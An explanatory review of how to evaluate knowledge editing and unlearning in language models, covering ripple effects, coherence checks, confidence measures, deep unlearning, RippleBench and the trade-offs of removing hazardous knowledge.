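With the smaller weight, 188 sightings are enough to bring the credence in B to 95%, and the probability that he is an architect becomes 0.67. That probability can't rise above 0.7, however strong the evidence about his school, because three in ten of B's graduates aren't architects. An edited model is therefore wrong if it still gives "architect" a probability of 0.20 or if it gives 0.99.

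### What happened after editing

Hase and colleagues made 5,000 test cases, resetting the Bayesian model after each one. They edited the language model by low-rank finetuning with a rank-one update, which they describe as very similar to ROME. *Accuracy* below is the share of cases where the language model's answer matches the Bayesian model's. *Error* is the average gap between the two models' probabilities. The table covers the cases where the edit changes the Bayesian model's answer to the downstream question.

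| Question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The edited fact | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Downstream fact, same subject | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Edited relation, another subject | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Downstream relation, another subject | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

By the standard three tests this is an excellent edit, since the model now gives the new fact and its answers about other subjects barely changed. But its downstream answers were nearly all wrong. The edit changed which downstream answers are correct, so the scores before and after it, 0.97 and 0.01, are measured against different answers, and the fall doesn't mean that the model forgot people's occupations. A model that kept all its old downstream answers would have scored at most 0.03 after the edit, and the edited model did no better.

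One edit changed Grace Stone Coates's university to San Salvador. In the Bayesian model, her most likely occupation changed from Hollywood producer to politician. The language model gave the new university a high probability but didn't change her occupation to match.

Averaging over all the edits hides most of this failure. Downstream accuracy then falls only from 0.93 to 0.76, and the error rises from 0.24 to 0.27, because about half the requests repeat facts already in the corpus and so require no change. Hase and colleagues also report separately on facts that the language model had failed to learn in training. Editing corrected all of these, and downstream accuracy fell only from 1.00 to 0.97. This is weak evidence of success, because the Bayesian model already included these facts and its downstream answers therefore needed little change.

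The test behind the 1% figure is also harsher than it looks. The formula for occupation uses only a person's possible schools. The language model had been trained on the corpus's ten sentences about Coates's own occupation, but these affect the formula only through the totals for those schools. Someone who had read several times that Coates was a Hollywood producer, and then learned that she had studied elsewhere, wouldn't normally conclude that she was a politician. The Bayesian answer makes sense if the edit changes her school and then draws a new occupation from those of that school's graduates, but the edit request doesn't include the second step.

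The experiment therefore shows that the edit did not spread along a dependency built into the data. It is weaker evidence that the edited model was irrational, because the corpus contained direct evidence for the old occupation. It would be fairer to ask about someone whose occupation never appears in the corpus, because the school would then be the only clue.

### Checks against the laws of probability

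Hase and colleagues also tested *logical coherence* by comparing the language model's probabilities with one another, which requires no Bayesian model. In the table, $A$ is the edited statement and $B$ is another statement chosen at random. The model's credence in $A$ can be measured by having it complete the sentence ("Coates educated at …") or judge the whole sentence true or false. $P(A)$ is the credence from the true-or-false judgment. The errors are averages over all edit requests.

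| Check | Error before | Error after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of completing the sentence with the object = $P(A)$ | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| $P(\text{not } A) = 1 - P(A)$ | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| $P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B)$ | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| $P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A)\,P(B)$ | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The model failed all four checks before anyone edited it, so editing didn't cause most of the error afterwards. Hase and colleagues think it had memorised the sentences containing "and", "or" and "not" without learning what those words mean. After editing, the model did noticeably worse on only the first check. Editing raised the probability of completing the sentence about Coates with "San Salvador University", but it didn't lead the model to call the completed sentence true.

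The last two equations hold only when $A$ and $B$ are independent. In the example of the two schools, the credence before the edit that Arthur Green went to school B is 0.17 and the credence that he is an architect is 0.20, which multiply to 0.03. But the true probability of both is 2/12 × 0.7, or about 0.12, because school B produces so many architects. A coherent reasoner would therefore get an error of 0.08 on this pair. This seldom matters when the second statement is chosen at random, but it matters a great deal for ripple effects, where the interesting pairs are dependent. For those pairs, an evaluator can use the general law $P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B)$ and check that "A and B" is never more probable than either statement alone.

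These checks don't require an answer key, so they also work for real edits whose consequences nobody can calculate. But they detect only contradictions, so a model that gives a probability of 50% to every statement and to its negation passes the second check perfectly.

### Larger models

Hase and colleagues tested a model with only 83 million parameters, and they acknowledge that a larger one with some logical ability might do better. They tried only one editing method. They also specified in the Bayesian model which relations depend on which, whereas a reasoner in the real world would have to learn this. A different Bayesian model might pool evidence across similar schools and produce different targets.

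The uniform prior is also debatable. It adds one sighting for every possible object, so its influence grows with the number of objects. With 1,000 possible schools, if nine of ten sentences favoured A, its credence would be only 10/1,010, or about 1%. This may partly explain why the language model, which learned to match the frequencies in the corpus, was already some way from the Bayesian credences before any edit.

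Nobody appears to have repeated the test on a larger edited model with calculated credences as the targets. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Believe It or Not*, which tests indirect consequences in Llama 3.3 70B, a model more than 800 times the size. They inserted 24 false facts, one at a time, including that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They then asked questions that never mention the inserted fact. For example, they asked the model to estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, which should be higher if the ovens run hotter.

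Slocum and colleagues compared a persuasive system prompt, a weight-editing method called AlphaEdit, and finetuning on 40,000 synthetic documents written as if the new fact were true. A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the new fact or the old one. Prompting and finetuning affected the answers to indirect questions, but AlphaEdit mostly did not. The failure of narrow weight edits to spread is therefore not limited to very small models.

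This test measures the direction of a change but not its size. If hotter ovens should add a tenth to the maintenance budget and the model predicts that the budget will double, the answer still passes. The scores also exclude the judge's ambiguous verdicts, although an ambiguous answer may be the right one when a consequence is only probable. Each set of documents was based on a detailed description of the invented world, including its implications, so finetuning may have taught the model some of the consequences directly. Slocum and colleagues wrote the descriptions partly to settle what should follow from an edit. If gravity obeys an inverse cube law, for instance, the description can specify whether the year is still the same length.

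Other work trains models on Bayesian answers. Ordinary editing pushes one answer towards certainty, which suits the edited fact but not a downstream fact whose credence should stop at 0.69. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of Gemma 2 9B that recommend one of three flights to a user and learn the user's preferences over five rounds. One version, finetuned on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, agreed with that assistant 84% of the time. Another, finetuned on the flights that users actually preferred, agreed with it 69% of the time. The original model agreed close to a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

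The Bayesian-trained model also made more sensible mistakes. When it chose wrongly, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last, compared with 48% and 26% for the other version. An editing method might train a model on calculated credences for the dependent facts. The flight task doesn't show that this would work, because its evidence is in the prompt and contradicts nothing the model learned earlier.

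### Two ways to read a credence

The invented language has no words for uncertainty, so Hase and colleagues could read credences only from *token probabilities*, the probabilities a model gives to the possible next words. A chatbot can also state its confidence. In his talk, Hase asks a model whether Beyoncé's last album is *Cowboy Carter*. It might answer "Yes" with a probability of 95%, or "Yes, I am 95% sure of it" with a probability of 100%. Both answers express a credence of 95%.

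An edit can correct the model's token probabilities but not the confidence it states, or the reverse. Suppose the model's credence that the album is *Cowboy Carter* should rise from 80% to 95%. If the engineer trains the model to give the title a probability of 95%, the model may still say that it is 80% sure, or state any other confidence. If the engineer instead trains it to produce the whole reply "Cowboy Carter, I am 95% sure of it" with a probability of 100%, the title must also have a probability of 100%, because the reply begins with it. An evaluator who looks only at token probabilities will then conclude that the model is certain.

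It isn't known whether a model's token probabilities or its stated confidence better reflects what it believes. Hase and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings shape the model's replies, may move uncertainty out of the token probabilities and into the wording, or encourage the model not to express it at all. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such training pushes stated confidence towards certainty. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Studies disagree about which of the two measures is better calibrated. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), the result can change with how the comparison is made, even when the answers are the same.

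A model's stated confidence is often much higher than its token confidence. In the tests reported in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above token confidence on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above the share of answers that were right. If an evaluator measured credence from token probabilities before an edit and from stated confidence afterwards, a difference this large could easily hide the edit's real effect.

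The choice also affects the coherence checks. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested an unedited model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 160 texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. They asked separately whether each label applied and whether it did not, so the two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1. With token probabilities, the sum was off by 0.293 on average and was usually too low. In 196 of the 480 pairs of questions, the model rejected both the statement and its negation. With stated probabilities, the sum was off by 0.122 on average and tended to be slightly too high. A commercial system called Jev, built to return probabilities instead of text, was off by 0.064. So a model much larger than the one in the testbed can fail the simplest check without any editing. To tell whether an edit made a model less coherent, an evaluator needs the model's score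 from before the edit.

Another option is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested this method on two-step questions, taking 16 answers to each from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. For Messi, the full question would be which league his club plays in, and the second step alone would be which league Inter Miami plays in. A model shouldn't be more confident about the full question than about the second step when it is given the right answer to the first step. Confidence measured by repeated sampling broke this rule on 31% of the questions.

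Directly elicited confidence had a much lower violation rate, as low as 4.9%, mainly because it was close to 100% for nearly everything. Matta and colleagues note that a violation can come from incoherent beliefs or from a method that mismeasures them. They propose first checking whether the method gives the same confidence when the question is reworded. Repeated sampling doesn't do very well on that check. Rewording a question changed its result by 0.163 on average, so some of the violations may come from the measurement.

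To test an edit, the evaluator should measure the output that people will rely on, which means token probabilities if a program acts on them and replies if users read them. The evaluator should measure the same kind of output before and after the edit. For unlearning, it is safer to test both. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) reports that training a model to state low confidence can leave its token distributions as sharp as before. A model trained to say that it is unsure who was prime minister in 2020 might therefore still give "Boris Johnson" a probability close to 1, and anyone who can see the token probabilities could recover the name.

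## Deciding what else should go when a fact is removed

Even if a model no longer gives "Boris Johnson" any noticeable probability, someone may still be able to work out the name from its other answers. This is the main difference between removing a fact and replacing one. When an engineer edits a model to say that Messi plays for Inter Miami, the evaluator can reason from the new club to its league, coach and owners. Removal provides no new object to reason from, but the evaluator can still check that the model has become less certain of beliefs that depended on the removed fact, such as the number of men who had been prime minister. The evaluator must also check the facts that imply the removed one, such as when Johnson succeeded Theresa May and when he left office.

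Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) say in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* that editing works from cause to effect and unlearning from effect to cause. This slightly oversimplifies the difference, because an edit can also leave in place premises that imply the old fact. If the edited model still lists Messi in Paris Saint-Germain's squad, anyone can deduce his old club. But that deduction at least conflicts with the model's new answer, whereas after a removal the model may contain nothing that contradicts the deduction.

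### Deep unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, turned the backward search into a definition. Let $K$ be the set of facts a model holds and $R$ a set of rules for deriving facts from other facts. The *deductive closure* $\Omega(K, R)$ contains everything in $K$, everything the rules derive from it, everything they derive from those results, and so on until nothing new appears. Suppose a method tries to remove the fact $k$, and the model loses the set of facts $U$. The method has *deeply unlearned* $k$ if

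$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\, R),$$

which means that nobody can deduce $k$ from what remains. If the model loses $k$ but keeps facts that imply it, the unlearning is *superficial*.

A model that had forgotten everything would pass this test, so Wu and colleagues also define a *minimal deep unlearning set* $U^*$. Removing all of $U^*$ blocks the deduction of $k$, while removing only part of it does not:

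$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U^*, R) \quad\text{and}\quad k \in \Omega(K \setminus U, R)\ \text{ for every } U \subsetneq U^*.$$

### A family with two right answers

The same fact can have several minimal sets. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an engineer wants a model to forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. Suppose the model holds five facts about the family: that Wyatt is Camila's child, that Xavier Ross is her husband, that Xavier is Wyatt's father, that Xavier is a banker, and that Wyatt was born in 1990. There is one rule, which makes a husband's child his wife's child too:

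$$(X, \text{husband}, Z) \wedge (Y, \text{father}, Z) \Rightarrow (X, \text{child}, Y).$$

Removing only the target fact is superficial, because it still follows from the marriage and from who Wyatt's father is. The engineer also has to remove either of those two facts.

Wu and colleagues score such outcomes with two measures. *Recall* is the share of a minimal set that the model has lost, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share:

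$$\text{Recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}.$$

*Accuracy* is the share of the facts outside that set that the model still holds.

| Facts the model loses | Can anyone deduce the child? | Recall | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child | Yes | 1/2 | 1 |
| Child and marriage | No | 1 | 1 |
| Child and father | No | 1 | 1 |
| Child, marriage and father | No | 1 | 2/3 |

The middle two rows are both perfect, so there is more than one correct ripple effect. If a fixed retain set included Wyatt's father, a model could fail the test despite having unlearned the target correctly. The evaluator should instead test the marriage and the father together, and accept a model that has lost either one.

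Logic gives no reason to remove the fact about Camila's marriage rather than the fact about who her son's father is. The choice may depend on who made the request, since the first fact is about Camila and the second is about her son. The AGM rules leave the same choice open when an agent must give up one of two premises.

The definition also leaves out two kinds of related fact. The first kind makes the target probable without implying it. If unlearning removes the marriage but leaves the fact that Camila and Wyatt share an address, a reader may well guess that they are married. The second kind loses its support when the target is removed. If the model's belief that Camila's mother has one grandchild rested only on Wyatt, that belief should become less certain. Minimal deep unlearning keeps it, and the accuracy score would count its loss as an error.

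### The first benchmark

In 2024, Wu and colleagues tested the idea by building EDU-RELAT, a dataset about 100 fictitious people with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. They used an invented family because real knowledge graphs had too many gaps. One graph listed some countries as neighbours in only one direction. They finetuned four models on the facts, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and made each model forget 55 family relationships, one at a time.

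Finding the best-matching minimal set is too slow in general (the problem can be NP-hard), so a program approximates it. It looks for every combination of facts that implies the target and deletes one fact at random from each. It does the same for any combination that implies a deleted fact, then restores whatever it can without making the target deducible again. Repeating this with different random choices gave between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the facts. Removing a single fact so that it can't be deduced from the rest could mean removing more than ten others.

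The four unlearning methods included gradient ascent and *negative preference optimisation* (NPO), which lowers the probability of the forget answers relative to the original model and is less likely to ruin the model. None reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. The best, gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, kept 77% of the other facts on average when its recall was at least 0.8. It could remove the target fact alone without a significant loss of other facts. The damage was mostly to other family relationships, where accuracy was about 0.6 for the two larger models, while it stayed above 0.8 for biographical facts such as jobs and birthplaces.

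A recall threshold of 0.8 is lenient. If a model has lost eight facts from a minimal set of ten, the target can still be deduced unless the model has also lost something outside the set. Two of the ten printed rules for "child" are also doubtful, because they make a child's spouse a child as well, so a woman's son-in-law would count as her child. If the benchmark applied these rules as printed, it would require a model to forget facts that don't establish the target.

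The kind of inference also matters. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports how far accuracy fell, relative to the original model, on questions that reach a removed fact in different ways. With one method on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell 63.5% on questions that chain two facts together but 27.6% on questions that reason backward from a false consequence. With gradient ascent, it fell 82.8% and 88.6% on those two types, but only 33.3% on questions that rule out every alternative but one. A test containing only chained questions would have missed the smaller drops on the other types.

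Some of these questions, however, are about consequences of the removed fact that don't imply the fact itself. For example, after the model has unlearned that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, one question asks on which continent he held citizenship. A model that answers "Europe" may have retained the country, or only the fact that he was European. To show that the country has leaked, an evaluator needs answers from which France can be inferred.

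### Searching for paths and cutting them

EDU-RELAT provides the facts and the rules, but nobody has such a list for a model trained on the open web. Wang and colleagues therefore get the facts from the model itself. Their method, DUMIC, starts by prompting the model for facts about the target fact's subject. It collects the people and things in the reply, adds others decoded from the network's middle layers, and prompts the model for how each one is connected to the subject. It repeats these steps for each person or thing until the path reaches the target fact's object or a maximum length. A language model checks whether the facts on each path imply the target, and the program discards paths containing facts that were missing from the model before unlearning.

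The last step chooses what to remove. Each supporting fact $t$ has a cost $u(t)$, the original model's confidence in it, and DUMIC looks for the cheapest set $C$ that breaks every path:

$$C^* = \arg\min_{C} \sum_{t \in C} u(t).$$

This is the *minimum cut* problem from graph theory. Suppose the target is that Ron and Ginny Weasley, from the Harry Potter novels, are siblings. One path goes through their father, Arthur, and another through their mother, Molly. With made-up confidences, the facts might be these:

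| Supporting fact | Confidence |
| --- | --- |
| Arthur is Ron's father | 0.95 |
| Arthur is Ginny's father | 0.80 |
| Molly is Ron's mother | 0.90 |
| Molly is Ginny's mother | 0.85 |

Breaking both paths requires removing one fact about each parent. Removing the two facts that link Ginny to her parents has the lowest penalty, 1.65, compared with 3.50 for removing all four. This keeps the facts about Ron's parents, though Ginny's surname remains a clue.

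The cut selects a minimal set by removing the facts the model is least sure of. This resembles epistemic entrenchment, but it ranks facts by the model's confidence instead of by reluctance to give them up. Confidence is a poor measure of how much a fact matters to the people who use the model. For example, the cut could remove an obscure fact about a drug interaction because the model is unsure of it, even though users may badly need it.

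Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. For each model, they targeted the 100 facts from the Harry Potter novels with the most supporting paths. They compared three forget sets: the targets alone, the targets plus all the supporting facts they had found, and the targets plus only the facts in the cut. In each cell below, the left number is how far the supporting paths weakened, from 0 (no change) to 1 (every path broke), and the right number is the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same.

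| Model and method | Targets only | All supporting facts | Minimum cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.799 / 0.885 | 0.963 / 0.707 | 0.926 / 0.745 |
| Qwen, NPO with retain loss | 0.555 / 0.948 | 0.947 / 0.613 | 0.883 / 0.891 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | 0.552 / 0.888 | 1.000 / 0.000 | 0.690 / 0.905 |
| Gemma, NPO with retain loss | 0.387 / 0.926 | 0.999 / 0.196 | 0.583 / 0.844 |

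Gemma got a perfect path score with gradient ascent because the training ruined the model. Its score on a reasoning test fell from 0.814 to zero, and a model that answers everything wrongly has no supporting facts left. The cut avoided this collapse and still weakened the paths more than training on the targets alone did.

The path score is an average, so it can be high while many targets remain deducible. If a fact has ten supporting paths and nine are broken, the score is 0.9, but the fact can still be deduced from the tenth. The search also misses paths. On Gemma, it found valid paths for 93 of the 100 targets, and about half as many paths in total as a search of a graph built from the novels. The average path score on Qwen fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, and Wang and colleagues suggest that incomplete search is partly responsible. The method works much better than removing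 facts in isolation, but it can't guarantee that a fact is gone.

### Measuring spread by distance

RippleBench, the benchmark by Rinberg and colleagues, relies on distance from the removed topic instead of deduction. Let $U(\theta, c')$ be the accuracy of the original model $\theta$ on topic $c'$, and let $\theta'$ be the unlearned model. For a target topic $c$, the ripple effect at distance $x$ is the average loss of accuracy over the topics at that distance:

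$$\mathcal{R}_c(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c'\,:\,d(c, c') = x}\big[\,U(\theta, c') - U(\theta', c')\,\big].$$

The result is a curve, which shows where the losses fall. A program produces the test in four stages:

1. A language model names the topic of each question in an existing test. A question about how anthrax produces its toxin becomes *Bacillus anthracis*.
2. A search system finds the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to that topic. It represents each article as a vector and compares the vectors, so closeness means similarity of text.
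3. A language model extracts facts from each article and writes five multiple-choice questions about them.
4. The evaluator puts the questions to the model before and after unlearning and groups the changes by distance.

Rinberg and colleagues derived 584 seed topics and 352,961 distinct questions from the 1,273 biosecurity questions in WMDP, then tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. Accuracy fell most near the target, and for nearly every method the loss faded with distance, though at different rates. With ELM, which trains a model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge, accuracy recovered smoothly as distance increased. Gradient difference and a method designed to resist tampering caused steep losses at every distance. Two of the methods produced nearly the same accuracy curves on other model families, so the pattern seems to depend more on the method than on the model.

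The models also did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on RippleBench questions about the most closely related topics. Even on new questions about the same topic, their performance fell much less. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular wordings more than they change what the model holds about a topic. A developer who looked only at the WMDP score might believe that a model had lost its knowledge of a subject when it had mostly lost the ability to answer those specific questions.

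I think that conclusion is probably right, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Experts wrote the WMDP questions, while a language model wrote the others from Wikipedia articles, so the two sets may differ in difficulty. The correct answer is also C for 44.1% of RippleBench questions and B for 37.6%. A model that had forgotten everything and always chose C would score 44%, well above the 25% expected from guessing on WMDP. The gap is also smaller when the benchmark measures distance by the similarity of the texts instead of by their rank in the search results. Crowdworkers found that the quality of the generated questions did not vary with distance, but this doesn't show how those questions compare with the WMDP ones.

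### Distance or deduction

Distance works reasonably well for finding topics on the same subject. When crowdworkers compared a very close topic with a distant one, they agreed with the ranking 85% to 97% of the time. It is unreliable at finer scales. The nearest neighbour of Agent Orange, the herbicide the US military used in Vietnam, is an album of the same name, followed by a food dye called Citrus Red 2. The Rainbow Herbicides, the family that includes Agent Orange, come third. The seventh-nearest neighbour of the 2001 anthrax attacks is a data leak at the genetic-testing company 23andMe.

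The same rank also means different things for different topics. Rinberg and colleagues point out that the 400th neighbour of influenza may still be closely related to it, while the 50th neighbour of the Hadza people of Tanzania may already be off the subject. A better search system could correct both problems, for example by separating the album from the herbicide.

No search system could use distance to determine which facts should change, because whether two facts are close is a different question from whether one supports the other. The table shows this for the request to forget who was British prime minister in 2020.

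| | Points to the removed fact | Doesn't point to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close in subject | Boris Johnson succeeded Theresa May | Dominic Raab was first secretary of state |
| Distant in subject | Dilyn, a dog who lived at 10 Downing Street in 2020, belonged to Johnson | Sydney is in Australia |

If models were scored against a curve that falls smoothly with distance, a model would be rewarded for forgetting Raab and remembering the dog. Rinberg and colleagues decline to say what a good curve looks like. They say only that when the goal is to suppress a whole subject, most people would want a large loss nearby and a small one far away.

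Deduction can separate a desirable ripple effect from collateral damage, but only for the facts and rules someone has written down or found, so it works best combined with distance. An evaluator can use distance to find where accuracy has fallen, then use deduction to check whether the lost facts lie on a path to the target. Losing a fact on such a path may be necessary, but any other loss needs a different justification.

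### Personal data

Social closeness predicts how forgetting spreads even less well than distance in subject does. *PrivUn* (2026) finetuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on news articles and on emails from the energy company Enron, then made it forget some of the personal details in the emails, such as addresses. Before unlearning, the model gave 14.53% of the details when asked directly. After gradient ascent on a fifth of the details, it gave 0.49% of that fifth and 0.43% of the rest, which it had not been trained to forget.

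The researchers drew a graph of who had emailed whom and measured how closely each remaining person was connected to the people in the forget set. This closeness barely correlated with how much the model forgot about them ($r = -0.05$). Gradient similarity correlated much more strongly, at 0.73 for gradient ascent and 0.55 for NPO. Similarity in the network's internal activations had a correlation of only 0.36. So if a company deletes one employee's details from a model, the people who emailed with that employee aren't necessarily the most likely to be forgotten too.

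This finding is about what unlearning does and is not a rule for what should change. Knowing who emails whom reveals little about anyone's address, so the links in the email graph don't show which facts can be deduced from others. All the Enron questions also followed one template, which may have made their gradients more similar.

*PrivUn* treats personal details as isolated facts with no logical connections. This is mostly true of birthplaces but less true of work email addresses. Many Enron addresses combine a first name, a last name and the company's domain, so someone who knows a few colleagues' addresses can often work out another. A model finetuned only on the news articles gave 4.95% of the details correctly after a few examples in its prompt. It may have inferred the pattern, or the emails may have been in its original training data.

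Whether the spread is desirable depends on the request. The researchers assume that a company can identify only some of the private data in its model but wants all of it gone, so they count losses outside the forget set as a success. If one employee asks for deletion and the model also serves as the company directory, the same losses remove information the company still needs.

### When the supporting facts are useful

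Removing Ginny Weasley's parents does little harm. The choice is much harder when the removed knowledge is dangerous and the facts that support it are useful. The forum post *critique of machine unlearning* (2026) sets out the problem with three facts, where A and B together imply C. To remove C from a model that can reason, an engineer has three options:

- The engineer can remove A or B, although people may need both for other purposes.
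- The engineer can disable the model's ability to draw inferences, which would make it useless.
- The engineer can block the inference from A and B to C while leaving all other inferences intact.

According to the post, the last option is unlikely to work because neural networks tend to learn simple functions and this exception is complicated. Training would probably produce either a shallow block that is easy to get around or wider damage to the model's reasoning. The argument is plausible, but the post includes no experiment testing it. If it is correct, the problem grows as models improve, because a better reasoner can reach C from more starting points.

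Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a fact such as a birthplace can be deleted more or less on its own, but the ability to write a software exploit draws on many pieces of knowledge, most of them harmless, such as basic programming concepts. There is no complete list of the facts and rules behind such a capability, so there is no minimal set to look for.

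One side gives priority to preventing people from reconstructing the removed fact. Someone who wants to build a weapon needs only one remaining route to that fact, so removing most routes may achieve very little while making the model look safe. The harm could also be enormous and irreversible, whereas a student who gets a poor answer about immunology can open a textbook. And once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't restrict who asks the dangerous questions. On this view, preventing reconstruction justifies losing some of the model's knowledge of virology.

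The other side gives priority to keeping the shared knowledge, because doctors need to know how toxins work and programmers need to understand vulnerabilities to write secure code. Barez and colleagues add that removal can weaken safety, because a model that no longer understands a vulnerability may fail to recognise and avoid it in new code. They also suggest that a model that has lost one route to a dangerous chemical might find another that starts from different materials. In that case, removal would have deleted useful knowledge without eliminating the danger.

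Part of this disagreement is factual, because it depends on what the person asking already knows, which the formal definition leaves out. If A is in textbooks, removing it from the model does little to stop a capable attacker, who can put it in the prompt. The engineer should then remove B, provided B is harder to find. This favours cutting paths at rare, specialised facts and leaving basic biology alone. The argument is weaker for attackers with little training, who may not know that they need A.

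The rest is a disagreement about how much benefit to give up for how much safety. If $v(t)$ is the value of fact $t$ to legitimate users, and $h(K \setminus C)$ is the chance that someone can rebuild the dangerous knowledge after the engineer removes the set $C$, the choice is to minimise

$$\sum_{t \in C} v(t) + \lambda\, h(K \setminus C).$$

The weight $\lambda$ represents how much value people should sacrifice to reduce the risk. Those who put prevention first would set it very high, which is close to requiring that every path be cut. With a lower weight, some paths stay open because closing them would sacrifice too much value. Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ from the model or its training data, and for most hazardous subjects $v$ and $h$ are rough guesses too.

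Both sides can agree on many requests, such as those to remove a home address or a rare private fact. Such facts have few supporting facts, and few people would miss the supporting facts if they were removed too. Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most workable use of unlearning, and the forum post also recommends unlearning for rare facts but not for capabilities. Barez and colleagues favour controlling who has access to knowledge that is safe with some users and dangerous with others. A hospital's model could then keep its knowledge of virology while a public model would not have it.

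If a developer chooses removal, the evaluator needs to know that before testing. For anthrax, the developer could list which topics the model must lose, which it may lose, and which it must keep. One developer might then accept a drop in accuracy on vaccine design that another would count as a failure, even if their models gave the same answers.

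## Scoring the tests and reading the scores

By this stage the evaluator has settled what the request means and has two lists of questions with acceptable answers, one about dependent facts and one about preserved facts. The same replies can put either of two methods ahead, depending on which edits and questions the evaluator counts.

### The procedure

1. Record the answers before the edit. The evaluator puts every question to the unedited model, along with any connecting fact that a question relies on, such as which league Inter Miami plays in. Coherence checks need a score from before the edit too.
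2. Make the edit and check that it took. This means asking for the edited fact in several wordings. After a removal, it means checking that direct questions no longer bring out the removed fact.
3. Ask about the dependent and preserved facts. Prompts, answer length and sampling settings should match those in step 1, and each question should start a new conversation so that one answer can't influence the next.
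4. Compare each answer with the acceptable answers and with the model's answer from before the edit.
5. Report the dependent and preserved facts separately, with the number of edits and questions behind each score.

Unless the test is about how edits accumulate, the evaluator then restores the original model before making the next edit.

A score that combines dependent and preserved facts would reward methods that do nothing. Suppose an edit has 5 dependent facts and 15 preserved ones, and the model knew all 20 before the edit. If the edit has no effect, the model still passes 15 of the 20 questions, or 75%.

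The model's wrong answers from before the edit are worth keeping, because the edit may replace one wrong answer with another, and an ordinary accuracy score misses that change. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* compares the model's most likely next token before and after editing, which requires no answer key. On zsRE's unrelated questions, MEMIT left that token unchanged only 45.1% of the time in an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3 model.

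### Which edits and questions to count

Cohen and colleagues have good reason to filter the tests, keeping only successful edits and questions that the model answered correctly before the edit. If the model still gives Paris Saint-Germain as Messi's club, then placing him in the French league is consistent with that answer, and the edit is what failed. If the model couldn't give his birthplace before the edit, a wrong birthplace afterwards doesn't show that the edit did damage.

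The first filter can make a method that rarely works look good. Suppose two methods each attempt the same 100 edits, with one dependent question per edit.

| | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edits that took | 90 | 30 |
| Of those, dependent question passed | 45 | 21 |
| Pass rate among successful edits | 50% | 70% |
| Pass rate among all edits | 45% | 21% |

B leads by 70% to 50% among successful edits, but A leads by 45 to 21 overall. The overall rate matters to someone who needs the edits to work. The rate among successes is meant to show how well a successful edit spreads, but here it is calculated over different edits for each method. B may have succeeded only on the 30 easiest.

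The evaluator can instead compare the methods on the edits that both made successfully. Suppose all 30 of B's successes are also among A's 90. If A passes 24 of those 30, it scores 80% on them to B's 70%, and its overall average is lower only because it passes just 21 of the 60 edits that B couldn't make. If A passes 15 of the 30, B is better on the shared edits, by 70% to 50%. Both cases produce the totals in the table, so readers can't tell from those totals alone which method is better on the shared edits.

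Park and Jo (2026) ran into this problem with real data in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They adapted MEMIT to two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which start with a row of blank tokens and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Their first version computed each edit with the whole answer blank. It often failed on answers longer than one token, because the model then had to continue from a half-filled answer. A corrected version also trained on half-filled answers. They tested both versions on 100 edits from the popular subset of RippleEdits.

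| Model and version | Edits that took | Logical generalisation, successful edits | Logical generalisation, shared successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA, first version | 18% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| LLaDA, corrected | 58% | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Dream, first version | 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dream, corrected | 70% | 0.22 | 0.50 |

The third column suggests that the correction more than halved logical generalisation. But the corrected version succeeded on many more edits, including harder ones, and on the edits that both versions made, the scores are identical. Multiplying the second and third columns gives a rough pass rate over all edits, which rises from 6% to 8% for LLaDA and from 10% to 15% for Dream. (It is rough because only some edits have a logical generalisation question.)

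The shared subsets contained only nine edits for LLaDA and eight for Dream. If each edit counts as one pass or fail, a score of 0.33 means three passes out of nine, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 65%. The correction could have done considerable harm or good without this test detecting it. Park and Jo therefore claim only that logical generalisation did not fall on these subsets. Shared subsets are also selective, because they contain only edits that the weaker method could make.

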